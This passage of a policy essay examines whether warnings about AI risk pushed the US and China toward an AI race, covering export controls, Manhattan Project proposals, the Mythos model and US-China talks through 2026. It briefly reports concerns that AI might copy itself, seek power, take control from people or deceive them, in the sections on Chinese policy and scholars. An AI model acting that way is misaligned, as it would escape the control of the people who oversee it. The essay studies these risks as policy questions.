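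Sullivan also said that safety rules would help the government move faster, just as they had once let railways run faster trains. Officials had made a similar point the day before in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI* (2024). They cited a ban on removing people from decisions about using nuclear weapons, and said agencies would experiment more once they knew what was off limits. This view suits a government in a race because it doesn't require a choice between safety and speed. It works for dangers that tests and clear rules can manage, but people who signed the 2023 pause letter thought that some dangers would require developers to stop.

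### Buchanan's account

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, had been a senior fellow at CSET before joining the White House. In December 2024 he discussed the memorandum at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. In the transcript, *International AI Policy* (2024), he ranked AI with nuclear weapons and space flight as a revolutionary technology, but described the new general-purpose models "without getting into the AGI discussion". He said one of the administration's aims was "making sure the Chinese don't build this technology on their own".

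Buchanan also pointed out that the Defense Department had paid for most earlier technologies of this importance, while private companies were paying for AI. When his interviewer said the largest companies planned to spend $300 billion on data centres in 2025, he replied, "Aren't you glad the government's not paying for it?" Three weeks earlier, the Commission had asked Congress to fund a program. An official could want the United States to win and still see no need for a Manhattan Project, since investors were already supplying more money each year than the original's total cost, adjusted for inflation.

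A year later, after leaving office, Buchanan traced his belief in the importance of computing power to the years 2018 to 2020, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. Researchers found in those years that AI models improved predictably with more computing power. He mentioned a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, then at OpenAI, and the release of GPT-3 that year. He and a few others arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power would matter greatly to national security, and spent two years getting the chip controls in place.

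On this account, technical results persuaded Buchanan, rather than a warning. The AI-risk community still played a part, because Amodei and some of his co-authors, who belonged to it or were close to it, helped produce both the results and the warnings.

He said that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", since the same chips could help China simulate nuclear weapons and break codes. He called the official reasons completely true, which does not mean they were the only ones, and added that his own view had always been "maximalist". He was cautious about AGI itself, saying he "would never advise a nation to bank its entire future on superintelligence", but he would never advise one to give up its lead in AI either. He worried more about repeating the history of the tank, which Britain and France developed in the First World War and Germany used better in the Second.

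Other evidence suggests that AGI mattered more in private than in the memorandum. Transformer reports that the export controls came partly from a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. It had little reason to invent this, because it holds grantees of its own main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, partly responsible for spreading that belief. In March 2025, the *New York Times* also ran an interview with Buchanan under the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Buchanan spoke to ChinaTalk with hindsight, and he disclosed that he advised Anthropic and other AI companies.

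Rivalry with China is much easier to find in the record. Transformer quotes Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior team "came back to China". Some of these officials probably wanted to stop China from reaching AGI first. Their public strategy was to slow China down, help American companies grow and make government agencies use what those companies built.

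### Trump and Vance on danger

In a June 2024 conversation with the YouTuber Logan Paul, Donald Trump, then running for president, talked about both the dangers of AI and the need to beat China. He called AI a "superpower" and its abilities "alarming". According to TIME's *Trump Worries AI Deepfakes Could Trigger Nuclear War*, his example was a fake video of an American president announcing that missiles were on their way, which might lead a rival to fire first. Trump said he had asked Elon Musk whether the rival could tell that the video was fake, and that Musk had answered, "there is no way".

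Trump also told Paul, "We have to take the lead over China," and complained that environmentalists' objections to AI's energy use could hold the country back. TIME does not report that he wanted a lead because of the danger he described, so the interview does not clearly show a warning feeding interest in racing. He was worried about people using existing tools to fake videos, not about AGI, and an American lead would not stop them. He said that "super geniuses" in San Francisco had helped him understand the technology and had given his campaign $12 million. His daughter Ivanka did not publicly praise Aschenbrenner's essay until September.

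On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Three days later he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach to foreign leaders at a summit in Paris on 11 February. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, and that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He promised that companies would build the most powerful AI systems in the United States with American chips. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". He thought the winners would be those who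 built power plants and chip factories.

Vance did mention some dangers, all of them things that people might do with AI. In an excerpt in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he said that authoritarian governments had used stolen AI for surveillance, propaganda and military purposes, and promised to block them. He also said that AI "will never replace human beings", so he was rejecting a large part of what the warnings describe as well as the caution they recommend.

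Vance sounded less sure three months later in an interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*. He said he was worried and had read the work of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo and his colleagues had published that April, describes a race between the United States and China that can end with AI killing everyone. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then be "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

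Vance therefore resembles the defence official in the invented example. He read a warning about racing, took at least some of it seriously and thought of China. But before *AI 2027* came out, he had already told the Paris summit that the United States would stay ahead, so reading it cannot have given him the idea of racing, though it did not change his mind either.

### A second Manhattan Project

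Later that February, Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited two of the laboratories that made the atomic bomb. At Los Alamos he told reporters that AI was "the next Manhattan Project" and it was "critical that we win this race as well", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). He made his "Manhattan Project 2" remark at Oak Ridge two days later, according to WPLN's *We’re at the start of Manhattan Project 2*.

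Wright may have known that the Commission had used the same comparison three months earlier, but he could easily have thought of it himself, since his department grew out of the Manhattan Project and he was speaking at its historic sites. He had come to Oak Ridge mainly to promote nuclear power for AI. In a March speech he said that the government should "get out of the way" of the companies, which is nearly the opposite of how General Groves ran the Manhattan Project.

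In May, Wright said that if China got a meaningful lead in AI, "it will be a different world in the future". The quotation comes from *Energy secretary ominously brags that AI is Manhattan Project 2* on Daily Kos, a partisan site that disliked his Manhattan Project comparison, but it fits his earlier remarks. Wright came closer than Vance to saying that AI would give the leading country a decisive advantage. He did not explain how the world would be different, and an official who thought only about trade and ordinary weapons might have said the same thing.

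The administration published its full strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. The plan opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It calls for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres, more use of AI by the armed forces and more exports of American AI to allies.

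David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency who co-signed the plan, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". As in the NSCAI's 2021 argument, this is a race for market share, in which a country that comes second can still try to win customers back.

The plan covers AI's dangers in more detail than Vance's speech. It acknowledges that developers poorly understand the inner workings of the most advanced models, and recommends research on interpreting and controlling them. It also calls for the government to test models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and raises the concern that the armed forces could not rely on unpredictable systems where lives are at stake. As in Biden's memorandum, safety work is meant to help agencies use more AI.

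One recommendation was to make agreements with cloud companies that would give the Defense Department priority access to computing power in a national emergency. This resembles the Commission's request for a DX rating, but the Commission had wanted AI companies to have priority immediately, in peacetime.

On 24 November 2025, just over a year after the Commission published its proposal, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission. He called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department would connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in a single platform, train AI models on the data, and create AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to show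 that the platform worked on at least one of them.

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to the Commission's program that either administration started. Trump's order compares it to the Manhattan Project, puts a government department in charge, sets deadlines and cites a race "for global technology dominance" as the justification. But the mission's goal is to speed up science with AI, and the order neither mentions AGI nor sets aside new money. The risks it addresses are mostly about security, such as access to data and models. An automated research platform could eventually help someone build AGI, but Trump did not set that as a goal.

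### Racing without the warnings

Members of the new administration openly mocked the people who gave the warnings. Sacks spoke of a "doomer industrial complex" that used fear to win favourable regulation, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, complained that international talks on AI kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. They still promised to win the race, which suggests that officials did not need to accept the warnings to want to race.

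A defender of the claim can reply that officials learned from the warnings that AI would be immensely powerful, but disregarded the same people's calls for caution. Wright's remarks fit this reply fairly well. He said it was "hard to overstate" what AI would do in defence, economics and science, and he showed little concern about controlling it.

The reply is less convincing for the people who ran AI policy. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The Action Plan presented AI as a source of prosperity and military strength, as nearly everyone in Washington had before 2023, and did not suggest that it would let one country disarm the rest. So these officials had mostly dropped the warnings' claims about AGI's power as well as their caution. Rivalry with China remained, and it was enough to produce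 a race in AI. But these officials did not try to build AGI, so their example cannot show that rivalry alone would produce a race to AGI.

The public statements of Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios may not match their private beliefs. Sacks was an investor in AI companies, Krishnan had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Kratsios had been an executive at Scale AI, and all three had spent years among people who talked about AGI constantly. Officials who want fewer rules also have a reason to play down AGI, because a technology that might soon exceed human ability sounds like something the government should regulate.

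The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the Biden and Trump administrations used every tool they had to push American companies ahead "in this race to AGI". Biden helped those companies with visas and power supplies, and Trump helped mainly by removing rules. Because the companies were trying to build AGI, the government was helping them toward that goal whether or not its officials believed in it.

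### Chip rules after 2024

Export controls are a better guide than speeches to what officials believed, because the case for selling advanced chips to China depends on what winning means. Selling them is reckless if the first country to build AGI will dominate all the others, but may be sensible if the winner is the country whose technology the most people use.

The Biden administration kept tightening its chip export controls until it left office. Nvidia had responded to the October 2022 controls by making chips for China that exchanged data more slowly but calculated just as fast. In October 2023, the Commerce Department replaced the data-transfer test with one based on computing performance, including performance relative to chip area. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the government should have used that measure from the start. In December 2024, the department also restricted the fast memory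 that AI chips need.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the "AI diffusion" rule that Sullivan had previewed in his speech. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, but most other countries were limited to roughly 50,000 leading chips each through 2027 unless they made special arrangements. Exporters would also need a licence to send the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) of the most powerful closed models to most of the world. The department gave misuse in weapons and cyberattacks as a reason. Such strict controls on finished models suggest that the rule's drafters thought a few of them might matter a great deal, though not necessarily that they expected AGI.

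Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was scrapping the rule, days before companies had to comply. Its policy on chip sales to China changed several times. In April it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip made for that market, and in July it agreed to allow the sales. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the much stronger H200 if the government received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the department began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

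Sacks defended chip sales to China, arguing that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Nvidia, which would make the sales, agreed. Anthropic took the opposite view, arguing in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that tighter controls and measures to stop Chinese companies from copying American models might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It said a lead that large would also help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts.

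In this dispute, officials who dismissed the warnings were willing to trade with China, while Anthropic, founded by people worried about AI, wanted to hold China back. This is some of the period's best evidence that catastrophic-risk framing fed interest in racing, because those who believed most firmly in AGI's power also wanted the tougher policy toward China. However, Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain from export controls even if AGI never arrived. Many members of Congress also wanted tighter controls for ordinary military reasons.

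### Mythos and the reviews

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to only a small group of organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By early May the White House considered the model a national security risk and opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from about 50 companies to 120, Platformer reported. Officials also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government customers too, which the company denied.

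The National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to search for weaknesses in Microsoft's products, and some officials were working to give other agencies access. Another group was trying to remove Anthropic's models from the government within six months. The administration had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow the Pentagon "all lawful use" of its technology.

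Mythos also led the administration to discuss a formal review of new models before release, an idea it had ridiculed when Biden's officials proposed it. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. The Commerce Department would review them through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had been Biden's AI Safety Institute until the department renamed it in June 2025. The warnings of 2023 had helped to create that institute, so the government already had a body that could test models.

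Platformer described the new mood as "a mild panic". Its columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic, had long thought the administration negligent, so he may have enjoyed the reversal. The directives that followed were milder than "panic" suggests.

Trump planned to sign an order on reviewing AI models on 21 May, but cancelled the signing a few hours before. According to *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026), Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had called to tell him that the order's 90-day review period would slow American laboratories in their competition with China. On 2 June he signed a nearly identical order with a review period of up to 30 days. Developers can choose whether to submit their models.

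Trump cut the review period by two-thirds after hearing an argument about China over the telephone. He was president for both versions, and the danger had not changed between them. This is unusually direct evidence of how appeals to rivalry can weaken a safety measure, though it is less clear that the argument itself persuaded him. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that would have to wait for the reviews, and Trump may have cared more about who was calling than about what they said.

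On 5 June, three days after asking companies to wait before releasing their most powerful models, he signed a second directive, which set out how to get "the most advanced, secure, and reliable AI systems" to the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

The danger that Mythos demonstrated led to both restraint and haste, partly because the White House was alarmed by hacking in particular. A model that breaks into computers threatens Americans if anyone can use it, but it is valuable to an intelligence agency that has it first, so it made sense to limit public access while speeding up official use. Haste makes less sense when the danger is loss of control, because a government that hurries to deploy a system it cannot control endangers itself.

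The episode also shows that a demonstration could persuade officials when years of written warnings had not. Aschenbrenner had predicted that AI breaking into critical systems would help bring on a government AGI project. The nearest sign of such a project came on the day of the second directive, when Trump told reporters that his team would "look into" giving the public an ownership stake in AI companies. Buntz cites a Reuters story, based on a report by the news outlet NOTUS, that officials had held early talks about buying shares. Trump described the idea as "a partnership with the American public". It is mostly a plan to share profits, and a government can own shares in a company without directing its research.

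### The proposed slowdown

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments that the Atlantic Council, a Washington foreign policy institute, described as a proposed slowdown of AI. Some of these companies had spent years telling Washington that China's progress made it urgent to move quickly. In *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), the institute's experts considered the effects on both countries and on "humanity at large".

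If AI companies slow down, their leaders have good reason to do it together, because each needs some assurance that the others will not overtake it, as in Bostrom's model of a race. American companies can give one another that assurance, but not on behalf of Chinese developers. A president who thinks AI is a contest for market share will see a slowdown as lost sales. A president who believes what the companies say about AGI would have more to fear from hurrying, but also from a rival that keeps going, and would need an agreement with Beijing or a large lead before a slowdown looked safe.

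The administration has since taken a step that preserves the American lead by slowing Chinese developers without limiting the pace of American ones. Chinese companies had got around the chip controls by renting advanced chips in data centres outside China. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies need a licence for such chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

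## What Chinese officials said and did

Supporters of an American race to AGI usually say that China is already racing or soon will be. Jacob Helberg said so when the Commission published its AGI proposal in November 2024. Chinese officials seem neither to have denied it nor to have announced a program of their own.

### No reply to the AGI proposal

The Commission published its report in Washington on 19 November 2024, a few hours after a Chinese Foreign Ministry briefing at which a spokesperson repeated Xi Jinping's call for more international cooperation on AI. Reporters at the next briefing asked about Pakistan, Brazil, Taiwan and Russia's nuclear doctrine, but not about the Commission or AGI, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2024* (2024). The ministry's transcripts for 22, 25 and 27 November don't mention either.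 The same is true of the Commerce Ministry's briefing on 21 November and the Defence Ministry's on 28 November. The Foreign Ministry sometimes leaves exchanges out of its transcripts, but state media would probably have reported a reply to the Commission's proposal.

When a reporter asked about new export restrictions that week, spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to defend Chinese companies. Export controls were already hurting those companies, while the AGI program was only a recommendation to Congress.

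The ministry does answer some American reports. In December 2024 it called a Pentagon report on China's armed forces "filled with bias", according to Xinhua's *China refutes US irresponsible report on military, security developments* (2024). The same month, Mao said a different congressional commission, which reports on human rights in China, had "no credibility at all", according to the state newspaper Global Times.

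It had also dismissed the Commission itself in 2017, accusing the members of "long-held and deeply rooted biases" (Bi, *China Calls U.S. Report On Trade Ties 'Irresponsible'*). The Hong Kong government condemned the 2024 report within a day, but *HKSAR govt strongly disapproves of so-called US commission 'report'* (Wang, 2024) quotes only objections to the report's statements about Hong Kong.

State media discussed the AGI proposal. China Daily relied on an American for its criticism, quoting Anthony Moretti, a communication professor in Pennsylvania (Xu and Yang, 2024, *US report on China slammed*). Moretti thought the Commission treated almost all Chinese technology as a threat and so left no room for cooperation. The Chinese scholar in the same article talked about trade.

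Global Times published the column *US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance* on 30 December 2024. In it, an expert at a research centre under China's industry ministry described the proposal as "a call to action for other nations" to put technological innovation first. The columnist also concluded that governments should concentrate people and money on major technical problems. An American proposal might encourage a Chinese race in this way. But the columnist expected AGI to improve factories, decision-making and cloud computing, and did not suggest that it would let one country disarm another or call for China to build it first.

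When the Commission published its next annual report, Global Times (2025) accused it of "excessive securitization". The newspaper used the political scientists' word to criticize the Commission's treatment of trade and technology in general, not of AGI in particular.

### The official record up to the Lima meeting

In its 2017 plan, China's State Council wanted the country to keep up with the world's leaders in AI by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It wanted the core AI industry to reach 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. It did not set a date for AGI. The council called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted civilian and military researchers to share their work, but it also wanted AI to stay safe and controllable.

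General AI became an explicit priority after ChatGPT appeared. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, told officials to attach importance to developing it and to preventing its risks. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is the usual translation of "artificial general intelligence", but officials also use it in the broader sense that Ngor Luong described for the Commission, so the Politburo may have been asking for either AGI or a Chinese ChatGPT.

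Chinese diplomats began to talk publicly about losing control of AI that summer. On 18 July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that countries had to stop AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and make sure people could "press the stop button at critical moments". Zeng Yi, who had signed both of that year's public warnings, told the same meeting that AI might cause human extinction. Zhang's quotations are from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement to restrain AI and chose statements that suggest China might join one.

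The warnings reached Chinese diplomats within weeks of the May 2023 statement, and those diplomats used similar language to ask for international rules. Asking for rules also suited China's interests, because a country that is behind in AI has little to lose from rules that restrain the leader, and China has a veto in the Security Council.

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls. In it, China supported talks at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI, and opposed using technological monopolies and coercive measures to hold back other countries' AI. Two weeks later, China joined the United States and other governments in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which called for cooperation on AI's risks.

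In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. The call was part of a long resolution on reform, in a passage on public safety that also covered food, medicines and biological hazards. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the committee may have been thinking of censorship and cyberattacks as much as loss of control over AI. A study guide for party officials suggests that some drafters did have loss of control in mind. According to *The Economist*, the guide told officials to give up growth that sacrifices safety and to make sure AI always stays controllable.

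In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a framework for managing AI risks, including the risk that AI might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. The same month, China and Zambia hosted a meeting in New York on helping other countries build up their AI abilities. China announced an action plan "for good and for all" there, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said at a briefing on 26 September. Chinese officials presented AI to developing countries mainly as something to share, and they would have had trouble saying that about a weapon that lets its owner dominate everyone else.

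Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, three days before the Commission published its proposal. According to the White House, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The NSCAI had wanted an American commitment of this kind since 2021. Biden and Xi did not set up a way to verify compliance, and the agreement did not cover AGI. But it shows that the two governments could agree on a specific danger from AI while competing over chips.

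### After the proposal

Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, came closest to giving a Chinese answer to American talk of a race when he spoke at Davos on 21 January 2025. MIRI quotes him as saying that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. Ding did not name the United States or the Commission, but Donald Trump had returned to office the day before, so the audience would have known whom he meant.

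In April 2025 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. He described the technology's risks as unprecedented, but most of his instructions were about becoming self-reliant in chips and basic software and putting AI to use. In August the State Council published targets for its "AI Plus" policy. The council aimed for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

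Premier Li Qiang had presented the diplomatic side of this policy on 26 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, three days after the Trump administration published *Winning the Race*. He proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and his government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and asked for a global framework as soon as possible.

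Luong and other analysts think China is trying to spread its AI as widely as possible, and the proposed organisation would help with that. Countries that get their training, standards and models from China are more likely to buy Chinese products later. David Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology, and in this respect Li's plan competes directly with his for customers.

In October 2025, the party's Central Committee adopted recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan that follow the same approach. It asked for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology, and for China to take the lead in industrial uses of AI. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power before 2030 would have had good reason to make AGI the plan's central goal, at least in secret.

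In April 2026, as relations over AI worsened, American officials accused China of taking the intellectual property of American AI laboratories. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the accusation "utterly groundless" and told the United States to stop "technological coercion", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). Chinese officials had not given the AGI proposal such a prompt, direct reply.

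### The AI dialogue

Less than four weeks later, on 19 May 2026, Guo announced that Trump and Xi had agreed during Trump's visit to China to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the White House had not yet formally confirmed the announcement.

China and the United States had held talks on AI once before, on 14 May 2024. China's Foreign Ministry put its North America department in charge, while the American side came from the National Security Council and the State Department. Geopolitechs infers that Chinese officials saw the talks mostly as a way to steady relations, and that the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing AI's risks. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about chip controls. They issued no joint statement and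 agreed on no projects.

American officials' descriptions of the 2026 dialogue left little room for slowing down. Trump told Fox News that he wanted guardrails, but that they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would look for ways to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". He had just mentioned the jump in ability that Anthropic's Mythos represented, and said China was substantially behind.

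Criminals with a powerful hacking model threaten both governments, so the two governments can cooperate against such criminals without either giving up an advantage over the other. An agreement to prevent losing control of AI would be harder, because it might require both to delay their best systems.

It is unclear whether the dialogue has produced anything. At the World AI Conference that July, Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" as AI advanced, according to Xinhua's English text, as quoted by MIRI. In September, analysts warned in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that the two countries were running out of time to do so. In November, the United States extended its chip controls to data centres that serve Chinese companies from abroad, so the talks had not stopped the contest over computing power.

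Chinese scholars have given stronger warnings than officials have. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, said in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and talked about existential risk. Yao, Zeng and the policy scholar Xue Lan are among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, so people with these worries have some official standing. Their positions show that the party tolerates the warnings and perhaps listens to them, but do not commit the party to acting on them.

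### DeepSeek

A company's release of an AI model did more than any other event to convince Americans that China was in the race. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI laboratory owned by a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek had trained it largely by rewarding it for correct answers to maths and programming problems. R1 came close to OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model on many tests, and anyone could download it for free.

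DeepSeek had reported a month earlier that the final training run for V3, the base model for R1, cost about $5.6 million at typical chip rental prices. That figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and chip purchases, but many people compared it with the entire budgets of American companies. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

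Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". Sacks said there was evidence that DeepSeek had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that V3 was roughly what one would expect from the steady fall in the cost of AI, and that export controls had become more important. Others thought DeepSeek's success proved that the controls had failed, because Chinese engineers had learned to be efficient when chips were scarce. Most of these people already held the conclusions they drew from DeepSeek's models.

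R1 showed that a Chinese company could get close to the American leaders, but it is weak evidence of what the Chinese government wanted. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had paid for the work with profits from trading shares. Premier Li invited him to a meeting held the day R1 came out, and Xi met him and other business leaders in February. By then DeepSeek had made its main advances, so the government seems to have embraced a success it had not planned.

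Liang himself was trying to build AGI. He told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that this was his company's goal, and that its problem was the American ban on advanced chips and had never been money. His account supports both the case for the chip controls and the case against them. The controls were slowing down a company that wanted AGI, as their supporters hoped, but they also gave the Chinese government a strong reason to help it get chips made in China.

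### The case that China favours applications

The Chinese government's targets and spending are the best evidence that China is not racing to AGI. Its AI Plus targets measure how widely people use AI, not how intelligent the best model is. In March 2025, officials announced a state-backed venture fund for AI, quantum technology and other fields, which they expected to raise about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. That is roughly $7 billion a year, compared with the roughly $80 billion Levin and Maas estimated for a modern Manhattan Project. The fund is only part of China's public spending on AI, but China has announced nothing close to a crash program.

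Chinese companies also give away many of their best models. This is a sensible way to win users and makes it harder for American companies to charge high prices. Giving models away makes much less sense for a state that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent control, because American laboratories can study the published models.

The main objection is that China may be pursuing goals other than AGI because it is short of chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' choice of goals to both the constraints on their industry and the government's priorities. If the chip shortage matters more, those priorities could change once it ends.

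Events in 2025 help separate the two explanations. In July the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia about possible tracking and shut-off features, then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In September the *Financial Times* reported that regulators had told the largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China.

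These regulators chose to protect demand for Chinese chips, even though this would slow China's AI companies in the short run. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably take every useful chip it could get. The regulators may have thought that the American chips were a security risk, or that China could win a long race only with its own supply. But if they had believed that someone would win within two or three years, it would have made little sense to accept the delay.

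### The case that China is racing or hiding its progress

The Politburo's April 2023 instruction is the best official evidence to the contrary. The Beijing city government followed it a month later with measures to promote general AI, including help with computing power and data. The city also supports an institute devoted entirely to general AI, led by Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist who returned to China in 2020 after many years in the United States.

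In March 2023, more than a year and a half before the Commission made a similar proposal, Zhu suggested treating general AI as the present-day equivalent of "two bombs, one satellite", the program that produced China's first nuclear weapons and its first satellite. He was then a member of China's national political advisory body. Zhu doubted that language models would lead to AGI, and wanted machines that learn a great deal from little data, as children do. He had therefore not taken the idea for his proposal from people who expected language models to become superintelligent.

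His proposal is good evidence that someone can call for an AGI program out of national ambition, without being prompted by extinction warnings. Like the Commission's proposal, it came from an adviser, and the government never announced the program he wanted.

William Hannas, who had told Congress in 2023 about Chinese work on AGI, thinks Americans look for that work in the wrong place. In a 2025 study for CSET, he and his colleagues described efforts in Wuhan to put AI into factories, public services and robots so that it could learn from the physical world, which they saw as another route to AGI. If they are right, China is racing to AGI through applications, and its focus on them is not evidence against a race. Their view is hard to test, because any ordinary use of AI would then look like progress toward AGI.

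China's large companies have stated their aims more plainly. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years, and its chief executive called AGI the company's first goal. That September he said the ultimate aim was superintelligence. Chinese companies have similar ambitions to American ones, though far less money. The government could be helping them toward AGI by supporting them with chips, electricity and contracts, whether or not it shares that aim. The AI Now Institute makes the same argument about American policy.

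Some of the other evidence is weaker. The Decoder, in its article on the Commission's proposal, reported that China had published 575,258 research articles against 359,415 from the United States, and had created more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programs since 2018. It also described plans to use AI for faster military decisions and autonomous weapons. These figures and plans show a large national effort in AI, but they would look much the same if Chinese officials had no interest in AGI.

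China could also be hiding a project. It built its first atomic bomb in secret. Early in 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, which suggests that officials now see these people's knowledge as a national asset.

But a secret sprint to AGI would need an enormous number of advanced chips, and China has too few even for its public projects. To hide one, the government would more likely wait until a company was close to AGI and then take over its computers and staff. Foreign intelligence agencies might get little warning of a takeover. Such a plan would also mean the race had not yet started.

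In July 2026, the Commission made its first official trip to China since 2019. Randall Schriver and Kuiken led a group of members to Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. They discussed AI with Chinese officials, researchers and business people. But Kuiken said they had failed to get many of the meetings they wanted, including some with leading technology companies, and that this was "itself a data point", according to the Commission's *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026).

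The refusals are hard to interpret. A company would have refused to meet the Commission whether it had a secret AGI project or only sold chatbots, because the Commission had spent years recommending restrictions on Chinese technology. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese science policy, told reporters that officials in Beijing did not regard the Commission as a neutral fact-finder. The Shanghai news site 观察者网 quoted him as saying that they would see risk and little strategic benefit in letting executives talk to it frankly. The site was somewhat scornful of Kuiken's complaint.

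More meetings might not have settled the matter either, since Kuiken had told his colleagues in 2024 to assume that China might surprise them.

China's leaders probably were not running a crash program to build AGI by late 2026. They wanted their country to lead in AI and were paying for many of the things such a program would need, and several Chinese companies were trying to build AGI anyway. That is a good reason to watch China closely, but Helberg asserted much more.

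### Did American talk of a race change Chinese policy?

American actions have influenced Chinese AI policy before. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of Go, a game with great prestige in China. That autumn the Obama White House published several reports on AI. Analysts who compared these reports with the State Council's 2017 AI plan found that the Chinese drafters had borrowed from them.

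The clearest case since then is China's push to make its own chips. The United States cut Huawei off from foreign factories in 2020 and restricted AI chip exports to China in 2022. In May 2024 China set up a semiconductor fund of 344 billion yuan, the largest of its three such funds. China had long wanted its own chip industry, but the controls made the need urgent and gave Chinese companies a reason to buy inferior local products. The push responded to what American officials did, and it began before the Commission proposed an AGI program.

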